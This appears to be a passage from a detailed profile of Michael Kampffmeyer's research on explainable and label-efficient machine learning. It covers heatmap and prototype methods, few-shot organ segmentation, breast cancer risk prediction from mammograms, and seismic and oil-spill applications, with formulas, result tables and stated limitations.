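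The method scored 0.79 on a standard measure, the area under the ROC curve. Given one abnormal and one normal voyage, it rates the abnormal one as more suspicious 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Deep networks did about equally well but needed more computation. This gives some support to the second reason, because operators get context for each alarm without losing accuracy. The score does not measure whether that context improves their decisions.

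### New insights

It is unclear from the announcement whether the new insights are about the disease or the model. Kampffmeyer's keynote included a good example of insight into a model, which used RELAX, a post-hoc method developed in Tromsø for networks that produce an embedding but no diagnosis. RELAX covers parts of an image, recomputes the embedding and measures how much it changes. It repeats this many times with different parts covered. The most important pixels are those that keep the embedding close to the original when they are left visible.

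The team used this on networks that search a database for similar CT scans of the liver. A network trained on ordinary photographs responded mainly to edges in the scan. Another, which the team had trained on unlabelled scans with medical knowledge built into the training, responded to features of the liver. Kampffmeyer presented the two side by side. A developer choosing between the networks could not easily see this difference from a list of search results.

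Insight into disease would be a much bigger achievement, but explanations can only suggest where to look for it. The chest-tube prototype from the group's X-ray study is easy to rule out as a medical discovery because chest tubes are familiar. If a model responded to a faint pattern in the tissue, however, a researcher would need other data, and probably an experiment, to find out whether the pattern was a sign of the disease or another effect of how a hospital takes its pictures.

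### Better models, and a reply to the critics

The fourth reason is that explanations can also help developers find faults in the data, as in the study that exposed printed hospital text as a confounder. This reason has the best evidence, and it gives Kampffmeyer a reply to Ghassemi and colleagues. They objected to using explanations as reassurance about one patient, but considered the same methods useful for troubleshooting and auditing a model. Developers are in a much better position than doctors to use explanations, because they can look at hundreds of them, form a suspicion and test it by altering the images, while a doctor has one patient and little time.

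With ExMap, which Kampffmeyer and Adrian Sletten presented in 2024, no person has to look at the explanations at all. It deals with models that fail on images without the confounder they rely on. Existing remedies usually require somebody to label which images have the confounder. ExMap works in two stages:

1. It computes a heatmap for each image from a model that somebody has already trained, and clusters the heatmaps. Images on which the model uses the same shortcut should end up in the same cluster.
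2. It treats the clusters as labels for the groups, and trains a model to do well on all the groups.

According to the abstract listed by the Norwegian Computing Center, ExMap came close to methods that have the real group labels and outperformed earlier methods that have few or none. ExMap answers part of Strümke's point about simplification, because its heatmaps only have to differ between images that the model handles differently, whether or not they make sense to a person.

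DIB-X, by Choi, Yu, Kampffmeyer and others (2024), builds the explanation into the training. It is based on the information bottleneck, a principle that one can write as

maximise I(z; y) − β · I(z; x)

Here x is the image, y is the label and z is the information the model keeps from the image to make its decision. I measures how much information two variables share, and β sets the balance between the terms. The first term rewards the model for keeping enough to find the right answer, and the second penalises it for keeping anything more. The information it keeps can serve as the explanation. Experts can also specify in advance what a reasonable explanation would look like.

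According to the Norwegian Computing Center's list, DIB-X gave better explanations and classified more accurately on handwritten digits and two marine datasets. This closely matches the fourth reason. But part of the gain could come from the experts' knowledge, which might also help a model that doesn't explain its decisions.

Explanations are less useful for finding gaps in the training data, another problem Kampffmeyer has discussed. Before the Northern Lights Deep Learning Conference in January 2025, UiT quoted Kampffmeyer, one of its organisers, on how AI can reinforce society's biases and how incomplete data can lead to unfair systems. A heatmap can show that a model relies on printed text, because the text is in the image, but it can't highlight a group of patients missing from the training data. A prototype model might still show that a new patient's image is far from every prototype,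 but the surest way to find such a gap is to count who is in the data and test the model on those who are not.

### Award, interviews and statements on AI law

Kampffmeyer's work received more public attention in 2025. In a one-page article on MedEx in EU Research (2025), Kampffmeyer explained how the project's methods could help detect disease earlier than is now possible. According to UiT's *News archive*, Kampffmeyer won the university's Young Researcher Award in April and was one of its youngest professors. Later that month, Pedersen (2025) interviewed Kampffmeyer for the newspaper Nordlys, mainly about advice for young people, in *Michael ble professor som 32-åring* ("Michael became a professor at 32"). UiT introduced the interview with a line about Kampffmeyer's research on more efficient AI models.

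UiT's staff page also lists an item by Kampffmeyer dated 15 November 2025, *Kunstig intelligens som forklarer hva den tenker*, which is the webinar's title in Norwegian. The entry has only a title and a date, so it could be a second talk or a late registration of the first. It does not show that Kampffmeyer made the case again or changed it.

No title in the Norwegian Computing Center's list of Kampffmeyer's works and talks concerns AI regulation, alignment or the general risks of AI.

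In popular science articles in September and October 2025, Eirik Agnalt Østmo, who has worked with Kampffmeyer on CT scans of the liver, discussed the AI law that Norway was preparing. According to UiT's summary, he explained that the law should make AI technology safe for everyone. In April 2025, two UiT researchers told Nordlys that they saw major ethical and legal problems in a municipality's use of AI for a report on schools.

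## Few labels, stated uncertainty and the centre's applications (2022–2026)

In 2021, Kampffmeyer's part of the centre took on the problem of scarce labels, which is especially troublesome when a model has to outline organs in CT and MRI scans. In few-shot segmentation, a person outlines an organ in one slice of one scan, and the model finds the same organ in other scans.

### Outlining an organ from one labelled slice

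Hansen, Gautam and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection-Inspired Few-Shot Medical Image Segmentation Through Self-Supervision With Supervoxels*, introduced a method that later papers call ADNet. Kampffmeyer was a co-author. The method has four steps:

1. A network turns the labelled slice into a grid of embeddings.
2. The program averages the embeddings inside the outline. The average is the prototype.
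3. For each embedding x in a new scan, the program computes an anomaly score, S = −20 · cos(x, p). Here p is the prototype, and cos is 1 when x and p point in the same direction.
4. Every place with a score below a learned threshold counts as part of the organ.

Earlier few-shot methods made prototypes for both the target and the background. This is difficult in a scan of the abdomen, where the background includes bone, fat and all the other organs. A single organ looks fairly uniform, so ADNet makes a prototype only for the organ and treats everything unlike it as background.

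Nobody has to label the training images either. The program divides each scan into supervoxels, which are small three-dimensional regions of similar brightness, and picks one at random to stand in for an organ. It takes two slices through the region, distorts one, and trains the network to find the region in one slice from its outline in the other. Hansen and colleagues reported better results than earlier methods on two collections of MRI scans, one of the abdomen and one of the heart.

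Kim, Hansen and Kampffmeyer (2025), in *Tied Prototype Model for Few-Shot Medical Image Segmentation*, identified three weaknesses in ADNet. It has only one prototype for an organ that may vary inside, it handles one organ at a time, and it uses the same threshold for every patient. Their Tied Prototype Model (TPM) describes the organ and the background as two bell-shaped distributions around the same prototype, a narrow one for the organ and a wide one for everything else. The probability that x belongs to the organ is

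P(organ | x) = π · N(x; p, σ_o) / [π · N(x; p, σ_o) + (1 − π) · N(x; p, σ_b)]

Here N is the normal distribution, σ_o and σ_b are the two spreads, and π is the share of the image that the organ is expected to fill. The background's distribution is centred in the middle of the organ. Because it is wider than the organ's distribution, it is the higher of the two far from the centre in any direction, so the model doesn't need a description of what the background looks like.

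In an invented one-dimensional example with spreads of 1 and 3 and π at 50 percent, the probability is 75 percent at the prototype, falls to 50 percent at a distance of 1.57, and is 5 percent at a distance of 3. If π is 30 percent, the 50 percent boundary moves in to 0.75. So π works as a threshold, and the right value depends on how large the organ is in the slice.

Kim and colleagues proved that TPM with one prototype is equivalent to ADNet if all embeddings have length 1. Any improvement must therefore come from what they added or how they trained it. They found that the usual training penalty does not lead to the threshold that produces the best outlines. A threshold is nearly ideal when the model selects as many pixels as the organ has. Nobody knows that number for a new scan, so the program estimates π from the organ's size in the labelled slice and the position of the new slice.

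The team tested TPM on the liver, spleen and both kidneys, using 20 MRI scans and 30 CT scans from public collections. The table shows the average Dice score, which is twice the area two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas, scaled so that a perfect match scores 100.

| Method | MRI | CT |
|---|---|---|
| ADNet | 69.5 | 44.4 |
| TPM, one prototype | 75.0 | 50.9 |
| TPM, five prototypes | 75.2 | 52.7 |
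| TPM, five prototypes, given the organ's true size | 85.4 | 72.3 |

Most of the gain comes from the better threshold. The extra prototypes add very little on MRI and about two points on CT. The last row uses information a hospital would not have, but it suggests that a better estimate of the organ's size would help more than anything the team has tried so far. TPM can also outline all four organs at once, with scores of 66.7 on MRI and 40.3 on CT. ADNet++, which extends ADNet to several organs, scored 46.9 and 25.4 with the same type of training.

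These scores are too low for clinical use without corrections. On CT, TPM scored only about 40 for each kidney. None of the targets was a tumour, and the assumption of a uniform target is less safe for tumours because they vary much more than healthy organs. Kampffmeyer has worked on tumours with other methods. UiT lists a 2026 paper by Østmo, Kampffmeyer and others on outlining the liver, its vessels and its tumours when the training scans are only partly labelled.

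### When several prototypes become one

Prototypes are also used in self-supervised learning. In a common version, the program makes two altered copies of an image and trains the network to match both copies to the same prototypes. The network gradually learns which images belong together.

The prototypes are supposed to cover different kinds of images, but many end up almost identical. Arteaga, Aasan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Prototypes Collapse*, traced this to training the network and the prototypes together against the same penalty. Early in training, the prototypes become more alike because this lowers the penalty, even though the network has not learned to distinguish more kinds of images. Kampffmeyer co-authored the paper, which the machine learning conference ICLR accepted for 2026.

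The remedy is to train the network and the prototypes separately. The network keeps its own penalty, while the prototypes become the centres of a Gaussian mixture, a set of overlapping bell-shaped distributions fitted to the embeddings. The program repeatedly estimates which distribution each embedding probably belongs to, then moves the centres to fit. Arteaga and colleagues reported that this eliminated the collapse. The more varied prototypes improved performance on later tasks in several settings, but not all.

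Unlike ProtoVAE, the new method needs no extra penalty to keep the prototypes apart. It is closer to KMEx, but KMEx finds its prototypes only after the network is trained. Although the paper is about training, the result also matters for explanations. If eight of a model's ten prototypes for a disease are copies, a doctor who looks through them learns much less than from ten different ones.

### How far to rely on a heatmap

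At the 2021 meeting in Oslo, the partners asked for ways to judge the uncertainty of an explanation. *REPEAT* (Wickstrøm, Brüsch, Kampffmeyer and Jenssen, 2024) addresses this for networks that produce only an embedding, the same kind that RELAX explains. The paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025.

REPEAT treats the importance of each pixel as a Bernoulli variable, equal to 1 if the pixel matters to the embedding and 0 if it does not. It estimates the probability q that the pixel matters and uses the variance, q(1 − q), to measure uncertainty. Suppose a program computes ten slightly different heatmaps for an image. If a pixel counts as important in nine of them, q is 0.9 and the variance is 0.09. If it counts as important in five, q is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25, the highest possible value. A user can then tell a pixel that is clearly unimportant from one on which the heatmaps disagree.

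Wickstrøm and colleagues report that these estimates were better than those of earlier methods at detecting images unlike the training data. They also used the estimates to find poisoned data, meaning images that someone has tampered with to corrupt the model.

A model can still be wrong when the uncertainty is low, however. If a network always relies on a hospital's printed mark, the mark will be important in every heatmap, and REPEAT should report that importance with high certainty. A doctor could easily mistake this certainty for confidence in the diagnosis.

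In 2025 researchers at the centre also studied uncertainty in classifying foraminifera, microorganisms with shells, and compared models with human experts. The comparison is useful because a model should be less certain about specimens on which experts disagree. UiT's list of Kampffmeyer's recent publications does not include this study, but it does include a 2025 paper by Dahl, Kampffmeyer and others on uncertainty in networks that detect edges in mammograms.

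### Four applications

The methods above are general, and the partners' needs were specific. The table compares four applications by what they offer a user.

| Application | Explanations | Uncertainty estimates | Stage | Kampffmeyer's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer risk (FlexLMV-Net) | Attention maps, shown for four patients | None for an individual patient | Study | Last author |
| Seismic interpretation (NCS) | Not among its stated aims | Not among its stated aims | Model released to the public | Not an author |
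| Woodpecker damage in power-line inspection (WOODWORK) | None listed | None listed | Published study | Last author |
| Oil spills at sea | None described | None described | Exploratory work with a company | Not named |

### Breast cancer risk

Screening programmes invite most women at the same interval, whatever their risk. Solveig Thrun of UiT is developing models that estimate this risk from mammograms, so that women at high risk could have more frequent checks.

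Radiologists compare a new mammogram with older ones, but the breast never lies in exactly the same position twice. In *The Impact of Longitudinal Mammogram Alignment on Breast Cancer Risk Assessment*, Thrun, Hansen and colleagues (2025) compared ways of aligning the images. The network predicted cancer risk best when the shift was calculated from the two images and then applied to its internal maps of them. When the network instead learned the shift from those maps, forcing the shift to be smoother and more anatomically plausible made the predictions worse.

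Thrun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly Aligned Multi-View Breast Cancer Risk Prediction from Variable-Length Screening Histories*, built on this with FlexLMV-Net. The model uses both standard views of a breast and up to three earlier examinations, and also works for a woman at her first screening. It lines up the older images with the newest one, computes what has changed, and decides how much weight each examination should have. The last step adds up the risk year by year:

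z(t) = b + h_1 + … + h_t

The risk of cancer within t years is 1 / (1 + exp(−z(t))), where z(t) is a baseline b plus an addition h_j for each year j up to t. The additions are never negative, so the five-year risk cannot be lower than the one-year risk. With an invented baseline of −4 and 0.2 added each year, the risk is 2.2 percent within one year and 4.7 percent within five.

The team used two public collections. EMBED, from Emory University in the United States, has 364,564 mammograms from 23,256 patients, taken with equipment from three manufacturers. The Swedish collection CSAW-CC covers 873 women with breast cancer and 7,850 without, all examined with equipment from one manufacturer. Neither collection comes from the Norwegian screening programme.

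The main score was the C-index, which measures how often the model assigns the higher risk to whichever of two cases develops cancer sooner. Guessing gives 50 percent. FlexLMV-Net scored 81.2 percent on EMBED and 77.1 percent on CSAW-CC, compared with 74.7 and 72.7 percent for the best earlier models. Kampffmeyer had co-written the papers on both earlier models. However, an earlier model was better at predicting five-year risk on CSAW-CC.

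Domain shift remained a problem. A model trained on the Swedish images scored 72.9 percent on the American ones, and one trained on the American images scored 72.5 percent on the Swedish ones. In these tests, a simpler version that used only one earlier examination did slightly better than the full model. Thrun and colleagues wrote that the models still needed testing at several independent centres and in prospective studies.

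In October 2026 Forskning.no published *Slik kan legene tidligere oppdage flere tilfeller av brystkreft* ("How doctors can detect more cases of breast cancer earlier"), an article about Thrun's work that UiT produced and paid for. The model in the article is most likely FlexLMV-Net. According to a caption, the model focuses on the same areas as doctors when looking for signs of cancer.

The paper's evidence consists of attention maps, a type of heatmap, for four patients whose tumours clinicians had marked. The model's attention was on average 8 to 12 times as dense inside the marked area as in the surrounding tissue. This suggests that the model was not relying on printed text or the edge of the image in those four cases. But the team did not test whether the risk would change if the marked tissue were different.

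The model's agreement with radiologists is better evidence that it can find existing cancer than that it can predict future cancer. If a radiologist can already see a tumour, the patient needs a diagnosis rather than a five-year forecast. The model would be most useful for a woman whose mammogram looks normal to a radiologist, but her mammogram has no marked area to compare with the map.

The model also does not indicate how uncertain an individual woman's risk is. The confidence intervals in the paper apply to the scores for whole test sets. Those scores do not show whether the percentages are correct, because they depend only on the order in which the model ranks the cases and would stay the same if it doubled every percentage.

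According to the Radiological Society of North America's article *Changes in AI Mammogram Risk Scores Over Time*, US guidelines for 2026 recommend that women aged 35 and over consider an additional MRI scan if their five-year risk score is above 1.7 percent. Some American institutions already use an approved model that estimates five-year risk from images. FlexLMV-Net's percentages would need testing before a clinic could apply such a threshold to them.

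### Seismic data and power lines

The centre's energy work has come closest to producing a tool that others can use. NCS, named after the Norwegian Continental Shelf, is a foundation model, meaning it learns from a large amount of unlabelled data so that users can adapt it to many tasks with few labels. A team from the Norwegian Computing Center, Equinor and Aker BP trained it on 829 three-dimensional seismic images, 27 terabytes in all, from Norway's national petroleum data repository (Ordoñez, Forgaard and colleagues, *The NCS-Model*, 2026).

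The training program cut the seismic images into small patches, hid 85 percent of them and trained the network to reconstruct the hidden ones. This did not require geologists' interpretations, whose incompleteness had been a problem in 2021. The team compared three versions, one trained on flat slices, one on solid blocks and one on sets of four slices through the same place at different angles. The program also sampled areas with few surveys more often, so that the well-explored parts of the shelf would not dominate the training.

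The team started all three versions from a network trained on ordinary photographs, because training from random numbers sometimes failed. They then trained each version on seismic data. This qualifies the centre's earlier judgement that networks trained on ordinary photographs were unsuitable for its partners' images.

To test the result, the team froze the network and used simple classifiers on its embeddings, including one that gives each point the majority label of its five nearest labelled neighbours. The tasks included finding salt and distinguishing packages of rock layers, and one test used data from outside the Norwegian shelf. The version with four slices had the highest average score, ahead of models trained on photographs and a seismic model trained on data from around the world. Its lead over the global seismic model supports training on regional data, but another model could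 still be better on some tasks.

NCS also lets a geologist search for places that resemble a chosen one. This is again comparison with examples, and the geologist can judge whether the matches make sense. However, the search does not explain why a classifier built on NCS gave a particular answer. In *Artificial intelligence for subsurface interpretation*, the Norwegian Computing Center (NR) describes the model as open source and suggests uses such as carbon storage and offshore wind. It names Equinor and Aker BP as development partners but does not report that either uses the model in routine work.

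Kampffmeyer took part in WOODWORK, a deep learning system that detects woodpecker damage during power-line inspection. UiT lists a journal article on it from October 2025 by Tran, Nguyen, Wickstrøm and Kampffmeyer. The project fits Kampffmeyer's research on scarce labels, since UiT's entries for November include Tran's work on fully automated power-line inspection with little data. None of the centre's user partners is a power-grid company, so WOODWORK may belong to the group's other work.

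### Oil spills

Oil spills dampen the small waves on the sea and show up as dark patches in satellite radar images, but calm water can look similar. The Norwegian Computing Center (NR) and KSAT are exploring whether foundation models can detect and map spills when given wind speed and direction as well as the image. This fits the centre's aim of using context. NR says the wind data improves the models' performance but gives no figures.

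NR does not name Kampffmeyer in connection with the oil-spill work. Kampffmeyer and some of the oil-spill researchers have worked together on FM4CS, a foundation model for Earth observation that they presented in 2025, but NR does not say whether the oil-spill project uses it.

In 2021, KSAT had asked for a measure of confidence as well as better detection. A customer who receives a warning needs to know how likely the dark patch is to be just calm water.
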